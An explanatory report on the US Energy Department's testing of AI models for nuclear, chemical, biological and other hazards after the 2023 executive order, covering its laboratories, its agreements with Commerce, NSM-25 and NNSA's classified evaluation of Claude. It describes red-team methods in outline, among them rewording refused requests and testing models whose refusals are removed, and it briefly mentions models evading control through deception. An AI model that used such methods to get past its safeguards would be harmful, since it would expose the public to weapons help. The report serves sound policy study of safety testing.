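# The US Department of Energy's AI model testing under the 2023 executive order, and what became of it

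## What did the 2023 order tell the Department of Energy to build?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to the US government on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions in it for over 50 federal bodies. Under section 4.1(b), the Department of Energy (DOE) had to develop tools and facilities for testing whether AI models can produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other hazards. It also had to develop measures to reduce the danger.

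### The department, its laboratories and the limits of an order

DOE is responsible for energy policy, much basic science, and the country's nuclear weapons. Much of its research takes place at 17 national laboratories, two of which, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as wartime sites for the atomic bomb. Contractors run 16 of them under an arrangement described in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). These laboratories may see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors would not. In return, they must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest, and not use their privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. That access matters for AI testing because a laboratory may need to handle classified weapons knowledge and a company's unreleased model at the same time.

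Within DOE, responsibility for nuclear weapons lies with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress established in 2000. NNSA says it also works on nonproliferation (limiting the spread of nuclear weapons) and emergency response. Three of DOE's 17 laboratories belong to NNSA: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The United States has not held a nuclear explosive test since 1992. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) explains that the agency relies instead on experiments and computer modelling, which requires very large computers.

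Six weeks after Biden signed the order, Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, made the case to Congress for using these institutions. Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, argued that companies could not know all the relevant threats because the intelligence agencies and the national security laboratories have much of the information. The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, where the law keeps the important facts secret, than for biology and chemistry, where universities and companies hold much of the expertise.

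An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own departments. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later president can generally revoke it. A president can therefore tell officials how to use the authority and money they already have, but only Congress can appropriate more money, and a new duty on private companies must be based on a statute.

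### Section 4.1(b), clause by clause

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop, and then implement, a plan for developing "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds". Harris and Jaikaran put the deadline at 26 July 2024. The order set no deadline for finishing the tools, so a department that had a written plan and some work under way by then could fairly claim to have complied.

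The order required DOE to produce a plan, but to carry it out only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations", so the building depended on money that Congress had approved or might approve later. The phrase is close to boilerplate. Nearly the same words accompany DOE's duty in section 5.2 to train 500 AI researchers, and section 13 puts the whole order under the same condition.

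The order also required the secretary to coordinate with other Sector Risk Management Agencies of the secretary's choosing. Each of these federal agencies looks after the security of one part of the country's critical infrastructure.

The order told DOE to use existing solutions "where possible", and repeated the instruction at the end of the paragraph without that qualifier. This favoured adapting the laboratories' computers, and test sets that companies or universities had already written, over starting afresh. But the tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", so DOE's tests needed tasks beyond the reach of current models. If the best model of 2023 could answer half the questions in a test, a model a year or two later might answer nearly all of them, and the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. The order does not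 specify how long "near-term" is or how to extrapolate. The two instructions also conflict somewhat, because an existing test reflects what models could do when it was written.

The tools had to cover at least six kinds of threat or hazard: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. A model that explained how to design a nuclear weapon would present a nuclear hazard, while one that helped a government hide nuclear material from inspectors would come under nonproliferation. Some categories overlap, so the power grid belongs to both energy security and critical infrastructure. Of the six, the order defines only critical infrastructure, using the definition in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

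Surprisingly, the list omits radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and cyberattacks, except as threats to infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order includes radiological weapons alongside chemical, biological and nuclear ones (together, CBRN). The list was a minimum, so DOE was free to add both omitted threats.

The tools had to evaluate a model's capability to "generate outputs that may represent" one of these hazards. This is a low threshold, and it covers a model's outputs rather than what a person could do with them. In section 4.4, the order assigned the wider question of whether AI could help someone develop or produce a CBRN weapon to the Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with DOE.

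A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or will reveal, scored against a stated standard. The order defines neither this term nor "guardrails", which DOE had to develop as well as tests. A guardrail is a measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model. It may be a refusal that the developer trains into the model, or a separate filter that scans the conversation and blocks a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. A laboratory that has found a way to draw out such answers is well placed to build the filter, because it has examples of what the filter must catch.

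The order required the department to do all of this work "solely" to guard against these threats. The restriction makes sense because a method that reliably gets weapons information out of a chatbot would also help the people the tests are meant to stop.

The order also told the secretary of energy to consult private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models), but only "as appropriate". DOE would have needed the companies' help anyway, because they had the models. Civil society groups would have been harder to consult about classified tests, because most people outside government lack the clearance to discuss them.

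### Testbeds, red-teaming and the Commerce Department

The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of tools and technologies, to help evaluate how well they function and perform. This definition is broad enough to cover both research and hazard testing. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* mostly describes experimental computers, from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, on which researchers try out new chips and software. It adds that teams also use these machines to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, because they offer neutral ground and can hold sensitive data. The order includes both uses. Section 4.1(b) called for testbeds to assess security risks, while section 5.2(g) directed DOE to use its AI testbeds to help build new models for science and energy. The number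 of DOE testbeds is therefore poor evidence of how much hazard testing took place.

The word "transparent" is also hard to reconcile with the subject. The Department of Energy runs testbeds at open, controlled and classified levels, and testing an AI model on nuclear weapons would normally require a classified one. Only cleared staff can repeat a classified test and check the results.

The order defines AI red-teaming as structured testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Usually a dedicated team acts as an adversary and looks for harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour or ways to misuse the system. Section 4.1(b) does not mention red-teaming, but DOE treated it as part of the task from the start. Fu told Congress in December 2023 that the department was already conducting such tests.

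Nor does section 4.1(b) mention the "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for the large general models that worried its drafters most. To qualify, a model must

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (training on raw data without human labels);
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- apply across a wide range of contexts; and
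- perform well, or need only easy modification to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, so the definition depends on what the model could do without them. DOE's own clause refers simply to AI systems and their capabilities, so it could cover a specialised program for designing molecules that is too small to meet the definition.

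The definition matters more in section 4.1(a)(ii), which gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the same 270 days to write guidelines for developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to use in red-teaming their own systems. Under part (B), Commerce was also to develop testing environments such as testbeds, and help ensure their availability, in coordination with DOE and the National Science Foundation. DOE had a supporting role in this work, rather than the lead it had under section 4.1(b).

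The Commerce duty also had a different purpose, which was to support the development of safe and trustworthy AI in general, along with technologies for protecting privacy. One result NIST lists under it is Dioptra, free software from July 2024 that measures how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Dioptra is useful to developers, but it does not test for knowledge of weapons. The order did not settle how the two departments should share the work where their duties overlapped, and they later made an agreement about it.

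### What the text left out

Section 4.1(b) provided no money and gave DOE no power to make a company hand over a model, before or after release. It called only for consultation with developers "as appropriate", and a developer could decline to take part without breaking any rule.

Section 4.1(b) did not require DOE to publish anything, or even to send its plan to the president. The drafters explicitly asked for publication when they wanted it, as in section 5.2(g), which required a public report from DOE on AI and the electric grid, and section 4.3, which required one from the Treasury on AI and cybersecurity at financial institutions. A failed test also had no consequence, because the text contains no pass mark, no obligation to warn the developer and no means of delaying a release. Section 13 ruled out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so nobody outside government could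 sue DOE for doing too little.

Some of these gaps are to be expected in an executive order. A president cannot appropriate funds, and publishing nuclear weapons questions with their answers would defeat the purpose of writing them. The lack of any instruction about results is harder to excuse. Section 4.4 required Homeland Security to report to the president on CBRN risks and recommend ways to oversee the models concerned, and a similar requirement for DOE would have been easy to add.

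Section 4.2 of the order required AI developers to report their training of dual-use foundation models, their security measures and the results of their own red-teaming. It did so under the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.1(b), by contrast, had the government build its own tests and placed no duty on companies.

### An example: a chatbot and a chemical hazard

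Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and DOE asks one of its laboratories whether the chatbot could help someone create a chemical hazard. Before release, the company has to agree to give the laboratory access to the model. After release, laboratory staff can use it like any other customer.

The laboratory's chemists then work out how to score "outputs that may represent" a chemical hazard. They look for existing question sets, as the clause requires, and write any questions that are missing. They might end up with 100 requests and a marking scheme that separates ordinary textbook chemistry from help that would matter to an attacker. They run the requests on a testbed and record the exact version of the model and its settings, so that another team can repeat the work.

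Suppose the chatbot refuses 90 of the 100 requests. That result mainly measures the guardrail. A red team then rewords the requests, or the company lends a version without the trained refusals, and the chatbot answers 70. The chemists judge 20 of those answers accurate and specific enough to matter, which is a better measure of capability. A careful laboratory would also ask people to attempt the same tasks with a search engine, because an answer anyone can already find adds little danger. Section 4.1(b) does not require that comparison, but the order's phrase about lowering the barrier for non-experts suggests it.

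To cover near-term extrapolations, the chemists add harder tasks that this chatbot fails and save them to test its successors. They also have to work on a guardrail, such as a filter built from the 20 worrying answers. They might then rerun the requests, along with harmless chemistry questions to check that students and industrial chemists still get replies.

If the filter cuts the 20 answers to three, section 4.1(b) does not determine whether three is acceptable. The laboratory can report the figure to DOE, and DOE can pass it to the company, which may install the filter or release the chatbot without it.

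## What did the laboratories already have, and what was delivered by the July 2024 deadline?

The national laboratories already had many of the computers needed for such testing. The Department of Energy has built testbeds for decades, and it counts dedicated AI testbeds at seven of its 17 laboratories. These range from single processors to large clusters, and some can hold classified data. Most are designed to compare computer hardware, but finding out whether a model is dangerous requires much more than hardware.

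### Machines for comparing chips

Developers train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. DOE's testbeds let scientists try GPUs alongside less common designs, since no single design suits all of the department's work. The main machines include:

| Hardware | Laboratory | What it offers researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Argonne | Training on one enormous processor with hundreds of thousands of cores |
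| SambaNova | Argonne, Lawrence Livermore | Training models and running them quickly |
| Groq | Argonne | Running models after their training is complete |
| SpiNNaker2 | Sandia | Imitating the brain's neurons at low power |
| NVIDIA Grace Hopper | Los Alamos | Combining AI with conventional scientific simulation |

SpiNNaker2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its design imitates the brain. DOE is also studying Intel's neuromorphic chip, Loihi, in the hope of saving energy. The department's inventory also includes some of its largest supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne.

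Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has the best-documented collection. The laboratory's *ALCF AI Testbed* describes the aims as evaluating how usable and fast scientific software is on AI accelerators (chips designed for AI) and learning how to connect the accelerators to its supercomputers. Argonne described its Groq system as having 72 accelerators, eight in each of nine linked computers.

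Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's AI Testbed gives researchers access to cutting-edge AI systems for science* gives a longer account. The manufacturers had designed the accelerators largely for business uses such as e-commerce, and Argonne wanted to know how well they would work for science. Researchers could apply to use them by submitting a project proposal. One team had trained language models on genomes to track the evolution of the virus that causes COVID-19, and won a Gordon Bell prize in 2022, a year before the order.

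Venkat Vishwanath, who leads Argonne's AI team, said the machines also supported "safe and trustworthy AI capabilities", but the projects the laboratory described in any detail were ordinary science. The testbed belongs to a facility dedicated to open science, so it would be unsuitable for asking a model classified questions about nuclear weapons.

### What a hazard test needs besides a computer

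A hardware comparison runs the same task on different machines. Researchers might run one language model on Groq chips and then on GPUs, and record the text generation speed and electricity use of each. In a hazard test, researchers judge a model's answers, and they can change the model or how they question it without changing the machine. The same model should give much the same answers on either kind of chip, so having both adds little to a laboratory's ability to do hazard testing.

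The team first needs access to the model. A laboratory can download an open model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and run it on its own computer in a secure room. For a proprietary model, the laboratory needs the developer's cooperation. The developer may let the laboratory copy the weights onto a government system, or give staff a connection to the company's computers. A connection is easier to arrange, but the laboratory's questions then go to the company, so staff normally cannot ask classified ones.

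The test questions have to come from people who know which details would help someone build a weapon and which are already in textbooks. People with the same knowledge must mark the answers, because a wrong design can look convincing to anyone else. For nuclear weapons, both the question writers and the markers need security clearances. Few AI specialists have that background and few weapons scientists have studied language models, so a laboratory has to have the two work together.

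DOE already had the secure computing this work needed. Even its classified testbeds are meant for "identifying the fastest and more secure AI hardware for our work", according to the department. But a classified machine that a laboratory bought to compare chips can also be used to test an open model on secret questions.

The laboratories also had relevant staff. In *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason* (2024), Gleason, a director at Oak Ridge, named AI security groups at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore. He described their work mainly as protecting AI systems from attack. For example, an attacker might plant false data where a developer will collect it, or paint a pattern on a military vehicle so that image-recognition software classifies it as civilian. Defending a model against these attacks differs from testing whether it could help a terrorist, but both require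 people who know how to make a model misbehave.

One Oak Ridge experiment came closer to the testing the order called for. Researchers used AI to modify existing malware, and the modified versions got past the latest commercial AI-based defences about 80% of the time. They shared the result with the vendors to help them improve their products. Success was unusually easy to measure, since malware either gets through or does not. Nobody can check a model's nuclear weapon design by building it, so a test in that field has to rely on expert judgement. Gleason gave no date for the malware experiment and did not connect it with the order.

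### What the White House announced

On 26 July 2024, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* that agencies had completed every 270-day action on schedule. It said DOE had "developed and expanded" its AI testbeds and model evaluation tools. The department was using the testbeds to evaluate models' safety and security, especially the risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. It was also exploring new hardware and software on them, including technologies that let computers process data without exposing private information.

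The announcement did not name a laboratory, a tool or a model that DOE had tested, and "developed and expanded" could cover almost any mix of new and old. The White House supported its statement about DOE only with a link to the department's testbed inventory. Apart from a short passage on red-teaming, the inventory is mostly about chips. In that passage, the department wrote that it was lending testbeds to several other agencies and collaborating on tests for risks that included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

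The inventory also doesn't reliably show what existed in July 2024. It is undated, and DOE has probably revised it since the deadline. It describes El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, as one of the fastest in the world, but in September 2024 Gleason still expected the machine "later this year".

Axios reported that DOE had expanded testbeds "for AI hardware and software, including privacy technologies". That was a fair summary of most of the inventory, but it omitted hazard testing, the part of the announcement that bore on section 4.1(b). Axios also observed that a future Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already finished most of the tasks. The White House therefore had a political reason to declare tasks complete, which is some reason for caution about a claim that came with so little detail.

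On 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary, the White House repeated that DOE had developed and expanded its testbeds and tools, and added that the department had "already used" them to test models' risk to nuclear security. This is better evidence than the July statement because it describes a completed use and names a hazard, but it covers only one of the six hazards in section 4.1(b) and includes no results. In the same paragraph, the White House said the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had agreements with two leading developers to test models before release, but it mentioned no such agreement for DOE.

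### The office that coordinated the work

The order also required DOE to set up an office to coordinate its work on AI and other new technologies across its programmes and laboratories. The office opened in December 2023, according to *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a department briefing for one of its scientific advisory committees. It covered AI, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. Its director, Fu, told the Senate in September 2024 that it worked "with and through other DOE offices". The office therefore set a common strategy and spoke for the department to Congress and other agencies, while NNSA and the laboratories did the technical work.

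In the briefing, also from September 2024, DOE divided its work under the order into promoting AI's benefits and managing its risks. Under risks, it listed "making testbeds available" separately from testing models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. This suggests that officials saw the testbeds mainly as machines to share, and hazard testing as a different activity. The word "available" also suggests that DOE already had the machines, although nine months earlier Fu had told Congress that DOE would "develop testbeds".

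The list of threats included radiological weapons, which section 4.1(b) had left out. But the briefing linked to the testbed inventory and not to anything on the hazard tests. DOE still keeps the two activities apart. Its current page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, has separate entries for adversarial testing and testbeds for developers.

Much of the sharing served ordinary research. Argonne lent its testbed to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives outside researchers computing time. Das (2024), in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*, put DOE's share of the pilot's computing capacity at about 90%. This contributed substantially to another part of the order, but it did not require anyone to test a model for hazards. DOE also used the word "testbed"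 loosely. In September 2024, Fu applied it to PolicyAI, a language-model project to speed up environmental reviews.

### The unpublished plan

The order required a plan as well as tools, and DOE appears never to have published the plan. Web searches turn up neither its text nor a GAO review of it, and neither Fu's written testimony nor the White House's statements about the department's testbeds give a title or date for it. A copy could conceivably be among the more than three million research items that DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information holds.

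The omission from the July announcement stands out because the White House did mention other documents that the public could not yet read. It said the Commerce Department had prepared a report on models with openly available weights and would release it soon, and that NIST had submitted a report on AI-generated content. For DOE, it mentioned only testbeds and tools.

Senator John Hickenlooper asked how DOE was working with other agencies on AI safety at a hearing on 12 September 2024, seven weeks after the deadline. Fu replied that the department was working on an agreement with AISI and that NNSA was already evaluating models, but did not mention the plan. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources published the hearing as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Das, who reviewed DOE's AI activities for the Bipartisan Policy Center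 that month, did not mention a plan either. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* cites section 4.1(b) itself for the secretary's duty to lead the development of testbeds.

A plan probably existed. The order required one by a fixed date, the White House declared all such tasks complete, and a short internal document would have met the requirement. DOE may also have had a good reason to keep parts of it secret, because describing what a weapons test covers would reveal what it misses. But the department could still have published the names of the laboratories involved, a schedule and a budget. Without at least those details, nobody outside the government can compare what DOE planned with what it delivered.

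### Old machines or new testing capacity?

The hardware supports the sceptical view that DOE met the deadline by relabelling existing computers. Argonne's machines were producing prize-winning science by 2022, and neither DOE nor the White House named a machine that the department had built for hazard testing by July 2024. Such a machine was unlikely, because Section 4.1(b) came with no money and Das notes that designing and building a supercomputer takes years of sustained investment. FedScoop describes a later platform at Lawrence Livermore that is plainly a testbed for models, since energy companies can upload a model and attack it to find its weaknesses. Nothing in the 2024 announcements matches it.

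Reusing computers also followed the order, which told DOE to use existing solutions where possible. It matters more whether the department gained new tests and people to run them, and Fu's answers at the Senate hearing are the best public evidence that it had both. She said that NNSA was pairing data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to test open and proprietary models, and called this "an area of intense work". NNSA could hardly have done this without access to models, expert questions and people to mark the answers.

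But Fu also said that NNSA had started before the order. Fu testified in December 2023 that NNSA was already analysing the outputs of AI models with industry. A month before the order, deputy energy secretary David Turk spoke of "developing methods for assessing and red-teaming AI models", according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023). Oak Ridge's security centre also opened in 2023. Das presents it as a response to White House directives on AI, but the 2023 order could have influenced only the last two months of that year.

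The evidence therefore fits "expanded" better than "developed". DOE already had the computers and had begun testing AI models for nuclear risks, and the order gave it a coordinating office, a deadline and a wider list of threats to cover. The department has published no figures showing how much the testing grew between October 2023 and July 2024, such as the number of models tested or staff assigned.

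The evidence for new capacity is even weaker for biology and chemistry. The September briefing listed both as areas of testing work, and Fu told the Senate that DOE was evaluating how people might misuse AI for such weapons. Neither named a test, and the White House did not mention biological or chemical hazards when it discussed DOE's testbeds in July or October.

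## How was the testing divided between the Energy and Commerce departments?

The 2023 order gave the Energy and Commerce departments overlapping work, most obviously in biology. Section 4.1(a) required Commerce to launch an initiative on benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and section 4.1(b) required DOE to build tests for biological hazards (Federal Register, 2023). The two departments agreed on how to divide the testing in the summer of 2024. President Biden turned much of that agreement into instructions with deadlines in October, and a joint taskforce brought in other agencies in November.

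### The agreement of summer 2024

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST, which acted for Commerce, sets out how the testing was divided. Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed it on 22 July 2024, four days before the deadline for DOE's testing plan. NNSA head Jill Hruby and NIST director Laurie Locascio signed in August.

The departments intended to announce the agreement within 30 days but waited until 30 October. In between, on 12 September, Fu told the Senate that DOE was working on an agreement with AISI. She may have meant another agreement, because the memorandum left some matters, such as protecting companies' confidential information, for later negotiation.

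DOE leads classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. It also performs classified and unclassified evaluations for chemical and biological threats, before and after a model's release, but Commerce leads the unclassified ones. Commerce also handles evaluations for cyberattacks, autonomy (a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction) and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop a system).

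| Hazard | Lead for unclassified tests | Lead for classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE | DOE |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce (DOE also tests) | No stated lead (DOE tests) |
| Cyber | Commerce | Not covered |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce | Not covered |
| Critical infrastructure and energy security | Commerce, by implication | Not covered |

The last row is odd because the order had assigned both of those hazards to DOE. The memorandum mentions neither, though Commerce's clause on national security, public safety and the economy is broad enough to include them. But the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), listed both among the risks the departments would evaluate. It also named classified chemical and biological tests as a key focus, although neither department had the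 lead on them.

Commerce took charge of negotiating with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. It already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August. Commerce would also put DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

In return, DOE promised its "best effort within existing processes" to meet Commerce's requests for time on its laboratories' supercomputers, which included four of the world's ten fastest. It also offered classified cloud testbeds to Commerce staff who had a security clearance and a need to know. Querying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the classified cloud was probably the more useful offer. DOE would also share the results of its classified tests "as necessary and appropriate"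 with Commerce staff who had a clearance and a need to know.

The memorandum created no legally binding obligations and transferred no money. Each department paid its own costs, and the work depended on the funds and staff each had available. The agreement was to last five years, until August 2029, but either department could leave on 30 days' notice. Fu and Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, were to coordinate it and expected to meet at least once a year.

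### What NSM-25 asked of DOE and NNSA

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, as section 4.8 of the order had required. As a presidential instruction, it carried more weight inside the government than an agreement between departments. But its section 8(b) made it subject to available appropriations, like the order.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) largely confirmed the summer's division. Under section 3.3(c), AISI would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, "not including nuclear risk", and DOE would lead testing for that risk. Section 3.3(f)(ii) filled one gap in the table by assigning classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA).

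DOE's main task was in section 3.3(f)(iii). Acting mostly through NNSA, the department had to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing of nuclear and radiological risks. The wording is slightly softer than NSA's, which had to "develop" its own capability by the same date. NNSA's system was to include:

- computers for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets;
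- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface for human red teams; and
- technical and legal arrangements for moving government, open-weight and proprietary models to the test facilities quickly and securely.

Arranging the transfer of model weights may have been the hardest part. Unreleased weights are among a developer's most valuable property, and unless companies agreed to hand them over, NNSA could run its most sensitive tests only on open models.

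NSM-25 attached these deadlines to DOE's testing work:

| Clause | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3(f)(iii) | Seek to develop the nuclear and radiological testing capability | 120 days: 21 February 2025 |
| 3.3(f)(iii)(A) | Use it to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | 180 days: 22 April 2025 |
| 3.3(g)(i)(A) | Develop a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, with Homeland Security and AISI | 210 days: 22 May 2025 |
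| 3.3(f)(iii)(B) | Send the president a first assessment, then at least one a year | 270 days: 21 July 2025 |
| 3.3(g)(i)(C) | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 270 days: 21 July 2025 |

Every date fell after the next president's inauguration on 20 January 2025, the earliest by about a month. Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the election, so his officials could start the work but could not ensure that anyone finished it. Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

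Under a second time limit, NNSA had to finish the initial evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model at the appropriate classification level. Developers usually allow outside testers only a short period before release, so speed matters. But the 30 days began only once NNSA had the model in a suitable form, so a slow transfer could still make the result too late to affect the release.

NNSA also had to test models without significant changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Fine-tuning can improve a model's knowledge of a subject or weaken its training to refuse certain requests. Testing fine-tuned models therefore gives a better idea of what a determined user could do with an open model, or a thief with stolen weights.

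The duty to report addressed a weakness in section 4.1(b), which had not required DOE to tell anyone its results. Each assessment for the president had to summarise the past year's nuclear and radiological evaluations, recommend whether to take corrective action, and judge whether the testing methods were adequate. The recommendation had to cover any steps needed to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of restricted data. The drafters evidently thought that a commercial model might reveal nuclear secrets, but they gave DOE no power to make a developer fix the model.

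DOE also had to send its evaluation results to AISI within 30 days of completing a test, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, section 3.3(e)(iv) made AISI the main channel for telling the developer. A warning about nuclear weapons would therefore normally go from NNSA to AISI and then to the company.

The instructions for chemistry and biology were less developed. The roadmap had to settle the scope and priority of classified tests, and include safeguards against anyone mistaking them for work on offensive weapons. Under NSM-25, DOE was to provide the expertise and facilities for the pilot, while Homeland Security was to supply threat information, help interpret results and advise on reducing the risks. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development*,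 interpret NSM-25 as making Homeland Security responsible for chemical and biological threats, in coordination with other agencies, which is a larger role than the text gives it. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the U.S. Department of Energy described NNSA as the lead on nuclear and radiological testing, but claimed only to "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological threats.

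### TRAINS and its ten laboratories

AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce (TRAINS) on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. The taskforce was to coordinate research and testing on nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber threats, conventional military capabilities, and critical infrastructure, which the summer memorandum had left out.

The taskforce's founding members from outside Commerce were DOE, the Department of Defense (including NSA and the Pentagon's AI office), the Department of Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

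DOE brought ten of its 17 laboratories to the taskforce. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists all three NNSA laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

The announcement said every member would lend its "unique subject matter expertise, technical infrastructure, and resources", help develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and take part in risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. It did not assign any laboratory a particular hazard or task. The NNSA laboratories could contribute weapons knowledge, and Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest had AI security groups, but it is unclear what AISI wanted from others, such as Brookhaven.

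Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) was unusual in publishing an account of its role. PNNL (2024) named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before deployment and look for risks to the public. Hodas wanted to study the strengths and weaknesses of new models to determine which safeguards they might need. Neither mentioned a specific model or hazard, so even this account describes only plans to test. It also suggests that some of the ten laboratories listed may have done little more than send a couple of experts.

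The timing was also poor, since Trump had won the election two weeks earlier and intended to repeal the 2023 order. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about the future of AISI.

### Why split the work, and where did it overlap?

DOE led the testing for nuclear threats mostly because relevant information is classified. When OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, it used no classified information and so could not assess some steps in making a weapon. OpenAI believed that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully help, but said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE. Commerce's AISI would have faced much the same problem without DOE's cleared staff and secure computers.

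AISI's early tests fit the division set out in the agreement, as neither included a nuclear part. In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST listed biology, cyber, and software and AI development among the areas covered, along with the model's safeguards. The two institutes then tested o1 on the same three subjects, according to NIST. The lack of nuclear testing in these exercises does not show that NNSA tested either model separately.

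The case for giving Commerce the negotiations was mainly practical. A developer preparing a release would rather deal with one office than with several agencies seeking the same model. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, quotes a senior official who called NSM-25 a "formal charter" for AISI and described the institute as companies' "primary port of call". NIST also had experience writing voluntary standards with industry, which suited testing that companies were free to refuse.

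This did not stop laboratories from working with companies directly. OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos to assess whether advanced models could help create bioweapons, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. The summer memorandum allowed this because it left both departments free to work with others. DOE had also long presented its laboratories as a shared resource. In September 2023, Turk told Congress that they "don't just work for the Department of Energy", Nextgov reported. But a company with its own laboratory partner had less need for a single point of contact, and Commerce might not know everything the partner had tested.

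The departments' testing overlapped most seriously in chemistry and biology. Open and classified tests are both useful there, because AISI could draw on outside experts, while tests informed by the government's secret knowledge of actual threats might reveal dangers that an open test would miss. But the results could conflict. AISI might find that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker little help, while a DOE laboratory finds in a classified test that the chatbot supplies a missing step. DOE could explain the problem only to cleared AISI staff, and AISI would then have to warn a developer whose own staff might have no clearance. Neither the summer memorandum nor NSM-25 settles which finding should prevail, or how much the developer may learn about what it has to fix.

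## How did the department test models for nuclear weapons risk?

From April 2024, NNSA's experts questioned Anthropic's Claude models on classified computers to find out whether the models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. In 2025 the agency also helped the company build a filter that looks for requests for such help among ordinary conversations. DOE led all government testing for nuclear threats, so it didn't have to share this work with the Commerce Department. Because NNSA has kept its results secret, most of the public information comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

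### Why a company cannot run this test alone

A developer can easily ask its own chatbot about nuclear weapons, but it can't reliably check the answers. The information it would need is in classified documents and the memories of people with security clearances. Hiring a former weapons designer does not help much, because the designer has to keep the same secrets after leaving the government. If a chatbot suggested ten values for some quantity, the designer would reveal the secret by telling the company's engineers which one was right.

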